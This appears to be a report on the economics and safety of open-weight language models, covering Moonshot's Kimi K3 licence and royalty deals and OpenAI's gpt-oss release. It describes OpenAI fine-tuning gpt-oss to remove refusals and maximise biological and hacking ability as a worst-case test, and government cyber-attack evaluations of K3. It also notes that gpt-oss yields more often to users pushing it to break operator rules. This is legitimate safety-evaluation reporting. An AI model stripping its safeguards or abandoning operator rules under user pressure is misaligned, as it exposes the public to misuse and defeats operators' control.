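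Harvey kept buying some closed models. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needed its Opus model for the hardest tasks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but other companies also divide their work this way. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, sends 80 percent of queries to its own models.

### Who gains most, and what customers pay extra for

Companies that build products on AI probably gain the most from an open release. By Mozilla's price comparisons, a company that spends $1 on the best open model would have spent $1.67 to $3.33 on a leading closed one. It saves 67 cents to $2.33, while the router, host, chip owner, chip maker and developer split the $1. The saving is smaller if the open model needs more tokens or more staff to do the same job.

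Chip makers and chip owners have the safest position among the businesses that earn money from open models, since they get paid whichever model or host the customer prefers. Hosts can grow very quickly, but each has to keep its chips in use while dozens of others offer the same models. Interconnects expects businesses around open models to capture more value in total than the leading closed developers, but to divide the revenue and profit among many companies. Even if that is right, a model's developer may receive very little of that value. Moonshot is trying to collect a share from hosts through its licence for Kimi K3.

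Customers pay extra for predictable service and for work on their own version of a model. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* lists guaranteed capacity, dedicated hardware and hosting for custom models alongside ordinary pay-per-token access. Custom work accounts for nearly all of the tokens Fireworks processes. Model developers can sell these services too, as Mistral does, but they compete for each customer with hosts that never paid to train the model.

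## Moonshot's Kimi K3: charging the companies that host it

Z.ai signed revenue-sharing agreements with cloud companies only after other hosts had served most of the demand for GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer founded in 2023, instead used the licence for Kimi K3 to require large hosting companies to sign a contract with it before selling access to the model. Moonshot has asked the biggest of these companies for up to 30 percent of what they earn from Kimi K3.

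Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* says the Kimi chat app's monthly users fell from more than 20 million to about 9 million by the end of 2025, as DeepSeek gained users. By then foreign programmers were discovering the open models, and in February 2026 Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its revenue in China.

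### Eleven days as a closed model

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026, and for the first eleven days customers could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and API. The API cost about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3 can work with a million tokens at once.

Moonshot nearly ran out of computing power within three days. On the evening of July 19, it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and reserved its chips for people who had already paid, according to TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. It released the weights on July 27, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). The download is 1.56 terabytes, and its licence also covers the code for training and running the model.

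Moonshot gained less from this head start than it could have, because it didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay. Other hosts could take on the customers it turned away.

More than ten hosts soon offered K3, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Several run the model on their own chips. DigitalOcean, for example, chose the hardware, adapted its software and checked the results against Moonshot's tests. Together AI announced a partnership under which it serves K3 from American data centres and will offer Moonshot's future open models. Hosting in America helps Moonshot reach customers who would not send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers.

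### What the licence allows

The licence that Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* sets out has five clauses.

| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone may use, copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, if they keep the copyright notice and obey the law |
| 2 | A company with a hosting business needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months |
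| 3 | A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" |
| 4 | Clauses 2 and 3 do not apply to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners" |
| 5 | Moonshot gives no warranty and accepts no liability |

Willison (2026) points out that the display rule in clause 3 was already in Kimi K2's July 2025 licence, which Moonshot otherwise copied from the MIT licence. The requirement for hosts to sign an agreement is new in K3's licence.

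Clause 2 defines a hosting business as one that lets other people use or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. It excludes finished products that build a model into particular features, and services that only pass requests to another host. A company like Harvey, which sells legal agents built on K3, therefore probably doesn't owe Moonshot anything, and neither does a router such as OpenRouter. Fireworks needs an agreement even when it serves a version of K3 that a customer has fine-tuned, because the clause also covers derived models.

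The $20 million limit applies to the total sales of the host and its affiliates. A cloud company with $25 million in sales has to negotiate even if only $100,000 of that comes from K3, while a start-up whose only revenue is $15 million from K3 does not. Interconnected calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that sells access to models exceeds it. A large host also needs the agreement for some uses other than hosting. Amazon could let its own staff use K3 without permission, but it would need Moonshot's permission to put the model in a shopping assistant for its customers.

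The licence does not set a fee. Passing $20 million obliges a host to reach an agreement, and the price depends on the negotiation.

### Can Moonshot enforce it?

K3 is open-weight but not open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that anyone can use a system for any purpose without asking permission, but clause 2 of K3's licence restricts large hosts, much as MongoDB's 2018 licence did.

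Moonshot would have trouble enforcing the licence against a host that ignored it. The text has no clause on audits, termination or which country's law applies. It also calls the weights "software", a mismatch that White and colleagues warned about. If a court decided that copyright does not protect the weights, Moonshot would probably have to prove that the host had accepted the licence as a contract. Moonshot would also have to find the host, which is easy if the company advertises K3 but much harder if it sells a fine-tuned version under another name.

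A signed agreement can deal with most of these problems because it can settle the governing law and the right to inspect sales records. Hosts gain from signing because Moonshot helps partners get the model running and doesn't require a certified partner's customers to display the Kimi name. A host that refused to sign would also risk losing early help with the next model. Moonshot's best protection may be that the hosts with the most K3 revenue are large companies with lawyers and public price lists, which have more to lose from a dispute than from a fee.

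### The 30 percent request

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported on August 26 that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3-related services on their clouds, in line with what it had proposed to other major customers, according to China Economic Review's summary of the report, *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

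The companies had not agreed which revenue to count. A specialist host sells K3 by the token, so its K3 sales are easy to add up. A cloud company may sell a bank one annual contract for storage, computing and a dozen AI models at a single discounted price, and someone has to decide how much of that price was for K3. Moonshot also wanted to verify how many tokens the clouds sold, but the clouds have to keep their customers' data private. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, access to data was the issue most likely to decide the talks, because business customers would want to know whether a Chinese company could see their requests.

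Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its service for hosted models, on September 21. 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* that revenue sharing had begun with this listing and that Moonshot was arranging similar deals with other foreign cloud companies. Alibaba Cloud has a comparable arrangement, although Alibaba's Qwen competes with Kimi. Smaller clouds had signed earlier, including the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International, which announced that it would share token revenue with Moonshot.

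No percentage is public for any of these agreements. The most Moonshot is known to have asked for is 30 percent, and Amazon was in a good position to refuse that because it had many other models to sell.

### A royalty compared with serving the model

A royalty's value to Moonshot depends on what the company would have earned by serving the same tokens itself. A job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens costs $24 at K3's list price, so a 30 percent royalty on it is $7.20. K3's serving costs are not public, so the following illustration uses gross margins reported for other developers and assumes that Moonshot and the host have the same costs.

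| Gross margin before any royalty | Moonshot's gross profit if it serves the job | Royalty if a host serves it | What the host keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (Z.ai's API, first half of 2026) | $5.90 | $7.20 | −$1.30 |
| 40% (Anthropic's forecast for 2025) | $9.60 | $7.20 | $2.40 |
| 82.9% (DeepSeek's API, as reported) | $19.90 | $7.20 | $12.70 |

Moonshot earns more from a 30 percent royalty than from serving the job itself whenever the gross margin on serving is below 30 percent. But a host with Z.ai's costs would lose money on every job under those terms and would refuse them. Hosts can afford 30 percent only if serving K3 is fairly profitable, in which case Moonshot would rather serve the model itself if it had the chips.

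The royalty is more attractive because Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve every customer. When a host serves a customer Moonshot would have had to turn away, the whole $7.20 royalty is a gain. When a host takes a customer Moonshot could have served, Moonshot gets $7.20 instead of the $9.60 it would have earned at a 40 percent margin, a loss of $2.40. At that margin, Moonshot comes out ahead as long as fewer than three quarters of the hosts' sales would otherwise have been its own.

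The royalty also limits how far hosts can undercut Moonshot. A host with a 40 percent margin spends $14.40 to serve the job, so without the royalty it could cut its price almost to $14.40. If it owes Moonshot 30 percent of the price, it loses money at any price below $20.57. This makes the price war in the break-even example very unlikely.

Wallstreetcn noticed that hosts charged very similar prices for K3. Together AI and Modal were close to Moonshot's own rates, and DigitalOcean was slightly cheaper. Hosts with different chips and software would normally set different prices for the same free weights. There is no evidence that Moonshot dictates its partners' prices. Scarce computing power could have kept prices up, as it did for Z.ai, but a shared royalty would also have this effect without any agreement on prices.

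Wallstreetcn calculates that if hosts sold $1 billion of K3 a year, a 20 percent share would bring Moonshot $200 million and a 30 percent share $300 million. The larger sum is close to what Z.ai spent on research in the first half of 2026. Wallstreetcn regards 30 percent as what a developer can ask for when its position is strongest. It doubts that Moonshot could demand so much for long, because another open model may match K3 within months and cost hosts less.

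### Revenue of $1 billion a year, profit unknown

Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released Kimi K2.5. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) cites a Chinese news report that some business customers had promised or prepaid tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity. Moonshot's revenue and valuation both grew after that.

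| Annualized revenue passed | Valuation in the next reported funding round | Valuation relative to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million in April | $20 billion in May | 100 times |
| $300 million in June | $35 billion in July | 117 times |
| $1 billion in August | About $50 billion in October | 50 times |

Quartz (2026) gives the April and June revenue figures. The $1 billion figure comes from a Bloomberg report, which *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) summarized on September 12. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Moonshot had recently given investors this figure, along with a target of $2 billion by the end of the year. No later revenue figure is public.

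Monthly sales rose from about $25 million in June to about $83 million in August. August was the first full month in which anyone could download K3, so publishing the weights did not stop Moonshot's own sales from growing very quickly. Royalties from the big clouds can't explain the growth, because Amazon began selling K3 only in late September. The sources credited subscriptions and Moonshot's own hosted models. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of revenue came from business use of the API before the new model's effect showed up.

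August may have been an unusually good month, since many people try a famous new model once. TMTPost also cautions that AI companies calculate annualized revenue over different periods, and that API revenue goes up and down with use. A company that sells tokens therefore can't be as sure of next month's sales as one that sells subscriptions.

Investors supplied far more money than customers did. Moonshot raised $1.9 billion in January and February and another $2 billion in May, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026). In July it raised about $3.5 billion, roughly twice the top of its original target range (TechNode, 2026). These rounds total about $7.4 billion in seven months, excluding the October round, whose size is not public. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company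 aims to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

Moonshot has not published its profit, its gross margin or the cost of training K3. A listing would require it to publish accounts, as Z.ai and MiniMax did. Until then, outsiders can make only rough comparisons. If Moonshot spent on research at the rate Z.ai did in the first half of 2026, about $630 million a year, it would need annual revenue of $2.6 billion to cover that at Z.ai's API margin, or $1.6 billion at a margin of 40 percent. Its target of $2 billion lies between the two.

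Moonshot might spend less than Z.ai on staff, as it had only about 300 full-time employees in July, but it spends heavily on chips. TMTPost cites a report that Moonshot has access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, one of its investors. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for older chips, renting that many would cost $350 million a year, or about a third of Moonshot's revenue at August's pace. TMTPost concludes that Moonshot still needs investors to pay for each new model, and will be self-supporting only when income from one model covers much of the cost of the next.

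### The chip rule and Kimi K4

In July, Moonshot was looking for more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for its next large model, Kimi K4, which it plans to make much larger than K3, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. American export rules bar the sale of these chips to China, but for years the rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting the chips in other countries and using them over the internet.

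A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals. Advanced AI chips now need an American licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Earlier that month, Moonshot had been looking for capacity at European data centres, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. After the US announced the rule, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

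The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Its recent releases have come about six months apart, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in early 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Several strong open models can appear within a week, so a developer with one major release a year would spend much of that year selling an outdated model, and hosts would have little reason to pay a royalty for it.

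Moonshot can still improve K3 without training a much larger model. In late October it launched K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, 11 points more than K3. Further training can't replace K4 indefinitely, but if K4 takes longer, it could keep Moonshot competitive for part of the wait.

Chips inside China are another possible source. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. These servers usually hold eight chips each, so even if the report is right, the deal would have added only about 256 chips to the 20,000 that Moonshot reportedly uses through Alibaba.

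The rule makes royalties more important to Moonshot. Amazon can buy Nvidia chips freely and serve K3 on them, so foreign customers can still use the model when Moonshot has no spare capacity. When foreign hosts handle requests, Moonshot can also use more of its own chips for training. But hosts can't train K4 for Moonshot, and the royalties depend on Moonshot having a new model that hosts want.

The contracts also give the US government more ways to intervene. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it unclear whether courts would let the government ban the use of weights that anyone can download, since the download might count as an exempt transfer of information. But a company that signs an agreement with Moonshot and pays it a share of sales is plainly doing business with it. If the US put Moonshot on a sanctions list, as Treasury Secretary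 Scott Bessent has suggested, American hosts would probably have to end these agreements, which the old K2 licence did not require.

### Open release or paid licensing?

For most people who use it, K3 is still an open release. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and a researcher can study its internals, and neither owes Moonshot anything. A software company can build a product on a modified version and may only ever have to display the Kimi name. All of them can keep using K3 if Moonshot raises its prices or goes out of business.

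For large hosts, the terms are much closer to an ordinary commercial licence. The weights are public, but a large host may not sell access to the model until it has reached an agreement with Moonshot. This also affects customers who can't run a model of K3's size themselves, which is nearly everyone. They can choose among many hosts, but a royalty limits how much money those hosts can save them.

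So K3 may show that a developer can publish its weights and still charge for the most valuable commercial use, but it doesn't show that a developer can profit from giving hosts a free model. In Habibi's theory, a developer has to keep its model closed to earn anything from access. Moonshot has found a way to keep some of that revenue while publishing its weights. How much it keeps will depend on royalty rates that only the parties to the agreements know.

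Other Chinese developers are divided over whether to follow Moonshot. According to Wallstreetcn, Alibaba has introduced a Qwen licence that requires large hosting businesses and large makers of AI programming and office tools to get separate permission, and it was considering revenue sharing. That would go further than Moonshot, which lets such tools use K3 for free. DeepSeek still releases V4-Pro under the MIT licence, and Tencent and the start-up StepFun have released models under Apache 2.0. Any good model under these last two licences gives hosts an alternative to paying Moonshot.

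The K3 licence does little for safety. It requires users to obey the law but doesn't forbid particular dangerous uses, and it places almost no restrictions on internal use. As a precaution with K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from parts of the training. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a comparable version without this precaution. Unlike a filter on an API, the change stays with the model wherever it runs. But the model still has most of the skill, and someone with suitable data could try to restore the rest by fine-tuning.

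## OpenAI's gpt-oss: safety testing before an open release

A developer that keeps a model closed can charge for every use and block people who misuse it. When such a company says it is withholding a model for safety, outsiders can't easily tell how much money influenced the decision. OpenAI has been in this position for years. In August 2025 it published the weights of two language models, called gpt-oss, after an unusual experiment in which it trained one of them to be as dangerous as possible and measured how dangerous it became.

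### From open research to closed models

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and its founders promised to encourage publication and share any patents with the world. But in January 2016 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email to Elon Musk and two other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He was responding to the fear that someone unscrupulous could use published research to build an unsafe system. He favoured sharing everything for the time being because it helped with recruiting. OpenAI released the email in March 2024, while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk.

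In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no API business to protect at the time, but it set up a for-profit company that year, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

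By 2020 OpenAI was giving commercial reasons too. It offered GPT-3 only through a paid API, saying that the income would pay for research, that few companies could run such a large model, and that an API made it easier to stop misuse. In 2023 it did not disclose even GPT-4's size, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Both reasons may have been sincere, and either one alone would have led to the same decision.

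### What OpenAI gave away

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presented the two models as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can sell access to them. It also published the software that prepares text for the models and example code for running them.

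OpenAI withheld the training data and training code. A rival could probably have used them to reverse engineer its technology, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also kept the designs and methods behind its most advanced models secret.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, performed almost as well as o4-mini, one of the reasoning models OpenAI was then selling. It matched or beat o4-mini in programming contests, competition mathematics and questions about health. It did worse on short factual questions, answering 17 percent correctly, against 23 percent for o4-mini. It was also easier to manipulate. In a test where a user tried to make the model break a rule set by the operator, gpt-oss-120b kept to the rule 78 percent of the time and o4-mini 92 percent, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model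 Card* (2025). A company that builds a product on gpt-oss therefore has to pay for some of the protection that OpenAI includes in its own service.

OpenAI had better models to sell. Its o3 was stronger than gpt-oss on most tests, and GPT-5 came out two days later.

### Why give away a model that good?

The Information traced the release to DeepSeek, whose success with open models led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to write that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-source AI. The Information expected OpenAI to win goodwill from developers and the US government by offering an American alternative to Chinese models. ScienceAlert reported that OpenAI was also under pressure to share more of its work in the spirit of its non-profit origins.

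OpenAI earns nothing directly when people use gpt-oss. It does not offer the models through its own API, and the hosts it worked with on the launch, including Amazon, Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten, keep what they charge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told VentureBeat that the company saw the release as complementary to its other products.

It is doubtful that gpt-oss is a complement in the economic sense, because a customer who can run it cheaply has less reason to pay for o4-mini. But some customers were never going to send their data to OpenAI. OpenAI's early partners included the French telecoms company Orange, and some partners wanted to run models on their own computers for data security. OpenAI also made gpt-oss compatible with the programming interface for its paid models, so a company can move a program to those models when it needs more ability. The open models handle only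 text, and OpenAI recommended its API to anyone who wanted images or built-in tools.

### Training the model for misuse

Before gpt-oss, developers of open models usually tested safety by counting how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can modify. To simulate such an attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained separate versions to do as well as possible at biological tasks and at hacking.

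Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's internal rules rate a model's biological danger as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the altered models with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that level, and with three open models from China: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

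| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists seldom write down | One point above o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below o3, and below an expert score of 54% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below o3, and below an expert score of 36% |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Three points below o3 |
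| Attacks on a simulated computer network, without hints | 0%, like every other model tested |

The altered model was generally better at biology than the other open models, but only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 in practical knowledge and a little ahead of R1 in finding errors in published procedures. It clearly beat all the other open models only on the unpublished procedures. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what anyone could already download.

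Training gpt-oss for hacking barely improved its performance. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, not because it lacked security knowledge. This was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it also suggested that an open model would become much better at hacking once developers made models better at long tasks in general.

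OpenAI also tried to make the weights less dangerous by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halving some other biological material. The halving had no clear effect. After both models were trained in the same way to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had been trained on more of that material.

### What the outside reviewers found

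OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to assess the method: the AI evaluation organization METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent. For example, it corrected a test that had overestimated performance and added the test based on unpublished procedures. It declined to repeat every test with stronger supporting software because it expected little gain.

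METR (2025) made 17 of these recommendations and counted 8 as implemented, while OpenAI counted 9. The more important disagreement was over the High level, because OpenAI had not published the scores a model would need to reach it. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally but did not share them or the reasons for them. The thresholds were important because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four established biology tests. Its rating below High seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, in which models look for errors in published procedures.

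METR also worked under restrictions. It signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions. It could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model, or what would happen if a well-funded biology company retrained gpt-oss for its own purposes and published the result. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took the test seriously, but METR did not endorse the release.

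### Measuring danger against what is already public

Wallace and colleagues did not train the Chinese models for misuse, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This strengthens their main conclusion, because gpt-oss would have stood out even less if they had. Other weaknesses in the study could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training data for the hacking version contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and a determined attacker might build better tools. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for dangerous work.

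A more basic problem with comparing a new model to existing open models is that small increases in danger add up. Suppose ten developers, one after another, publish a model that scores three points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. Each can truthfully report that it added very little, but the tenth model scores 30 points higher than the best open model did at the start. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider the total danger as well as the increase. OpenAI did both, since it also checked gpt-oss against the High level, but only OpenAI knew exactly where that level was.

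The result also depends on the release date. SecureBio compared the altered gpt-oss with R1, then the strongest open model available to it, and found gpt-oss generally better. Kimi K2 and the new Qwen model, which came out while OpenAI was still testing, were about as good as gpt-oss. OpenAI had delayed the release twice that summer. It promised "something amazing" when it announced the first delay (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*), and it wanted the second to run more safety tests. Because competitors had caught up by August, gpt-oss added less danger than it would have in June.

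For the same reason, gpt-oss would have been worth less as a paid product, which in Habibi's theory makes a company more willing to release it. A small lead also means that the release gives attackers little they don't already have. The commercial and safety cases for releasing gpt-oss therefore both grew stronger as Chinese developers improved their models. A large lead would have given OpenAI both commercial and safety reasons to keep the model closed, so it is hard to infer a company's real motive from what it releases.

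### Why mistakes are harder to correct

If OpenAI discovers that people are misusing a model on its own service, it can add a filter, close their accounts or withdraw the model. It told users of gpt-oss that it would have none of these options once it released the weights. It offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems after the release, but the findings could improve only later models or the precautions that users chose to take. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, an August 2026 paper on testing open models, also argues for testing before release, because an attacker with the weights faces almost none of the protections that surround a hosted model.

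A closed developer can even sell a model that fails a safety test. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, one above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with suitable tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. If it had released the weights, anyone who downloaded them could have run the model without those safeguards.

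A developer that releases a model openly also has to allow for later improvements in how people use it. Someone may find a better training method or build better tools a year after the release, and both will work on the old weights. Tests before release can therefore show only what was possible at the time.

### Would a company in a hurry pay for this?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the cost of its misuse study, but its figures allow a rough comparison with the cost of training. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. If OpenAI used as much computing as the attacker it imagined, the study cost at least $1 million, about a quarter as much as the final training run. The study also needed nineteen scientists with doctorates to set the expert score for one biology test and twelve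 for another.

A small developer could find that money, but delaying a launch may cost it more. Moonshot's monthly sales grew by about $58 million between June and August 2026, after it launched Kimi K3. If K3 brought in the whole increase, launching it three weeks later would have postponed roughly $40 million in sales. OpenAI had no such sales to postpone with gpt-oss, because it never planned to sell access to the model.

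However, a developer can sell the model as a closed one while it runs the tests, as Moonshot did with K3 for eleven days and Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2 for ten weeks.

Testing a model while it is still closed protects the public only if a bad result can stop the open release. When Moonshot launched K3, it promised to publish the weights by July 27, and a company that breaks such a promise loses some of the goodwill it hoped to gain. Developers under this pressure will probably pay for tests they expect to pass, but they have much less reason to pay for one that could force them to keep a model closed, unless customers, investors or the law demand it.

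### How Kimi K3 was tested

For K3, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the safety test that came out before the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

| | gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Kimi K3, 2026 |
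|---|---|---|
| Who tested it | OpenAI, with outside reviewers | UK and US government institutes |
| Subjects | Biology and hacking | Hacking |
| Version tested | Trained for misuse | As Moonshot hosted it |
| Compared with the best open models | Slightly better in biology | Better at hacking |
| Compared with the best closed models | Mostly below o3 | Well below the leaders |

In one test, K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in, though the simulation had no defenders trying to stop it. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting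 any of this.

A year earlier, no model in OpenAI's study could complete a simulated attack without hints. The two simulations differ, so the scores aren't comparable, but open models have clearly improved at the kind of long tasks that gpt-oss failed. The institutes did not train K3 for hacking, so an attacker could achieve more than they measured. They are, however, independent of Moonshot, whereas OpenAI designed its own test and decided what its reviewers could ask for.

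Other developers now measure their models against K3, as OpenAI did with Kimi K2. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people worked on a biological planning task with the Beam model and ten others with K3. The K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, which Beam's developer took as slight evidence that its model was safer. The evidence is very slight, because one person earned 56 of the K3 group's 66 points and the other nine averaged 1.1. The trial included no laboratory work.

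*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on an open model family unrelated to Kimi K2, describes far broader safety testing. Its developers ran 88 sets of safety questions on each model, producing 16,458 graded answers per model, and used K3 and a DeepSeek model for comparison. They also gave the model 311 tasks as an agent, some of them malicious. An open developer can evidently afford broad testing. But these tests mostly show how the published version behaves, and Wallace and colleagues' objection to refusal tests applies to them too.

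### OpenAI's open models since gpt-oss

OpenAI's later open models have been specialized. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two versions of gpt-oss that check messages against rules a developer has written. OpenAI did not repeat the misuse study for them because it had added no new biological or hacking data. That is reasonable for a small change to a tested model, and it spreads the cost of the original study over more releases. In 2026 OpenAI published Privacy Filter, a small model that removes personal information from text and can run on a user's own computer. It has also released circuit-sparsity, a research model with 0.4 billion parameters. In September 2026 it opened the code of the software around Codex, its programming tool, according to 智东西's *刚刚，OpenAI版Muse来了！GPT-6.1价格打骨折，被曝要融资超2000亿* (2026), but that software is not a model.

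OpenAI listed no open-weight models among its releases between July 9 and November 4, 2026, but it still finds gpt-oss useful. In August 2026, it used the larger version to demonstrate the speed of its own new chip, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. Because the weights are public, other chip makers can run the same model and compare speeds.

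OpenAI's reasoning in 2025 would allow it to publish a new model no more capable than Kimi K3, since attackers can already download K3. OpenAI may have decided that models at that level are too dangerous to release, even if similar ones are already available. But a free model as good as K3 would also compete with the cheaper models OpenAI sells, and it would bring less goodwill than gpt-oss did because developers and officials who want American open models can now get large ones from Meta and Nvidia.

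## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 restarted an argument inside the US government over whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Within two weeks, the largest American technology companies had publicly taken sides. Most of their arguments were years old, but by 2026 there was much better evidence on how capable open models were and how far they trailed closed ones.

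### Restrictions that Washington considered

Some officials had already tried to restrict Chinese models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals.

| Proposal | How it would have worked |
|---|---|
| Entity List | The Commerce Department would have put Chinese AI laboratories on its blacklist of foreign organizations, effectively cutting off American access without a licence |
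| Security advisory | Two government security offices would have warned companies about Chinese laboratories |
| Executive order on hosting | American companies could have hosted a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for breaches |
| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models |

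Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

After K3 appeared, the administration defended open models in general but attacked how Moonshot had made this one. A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models by training K3 on their answers. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials named Anthropic's Fable as the model Moonshot had copied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and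 Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought additions to the Entity List seemed certain and noted that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions on open weights.

A few days after Bessent made this threat, Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule. Blacklisting the company after that could not have removed K3 from anyone's computer.

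### The open letter of July 24

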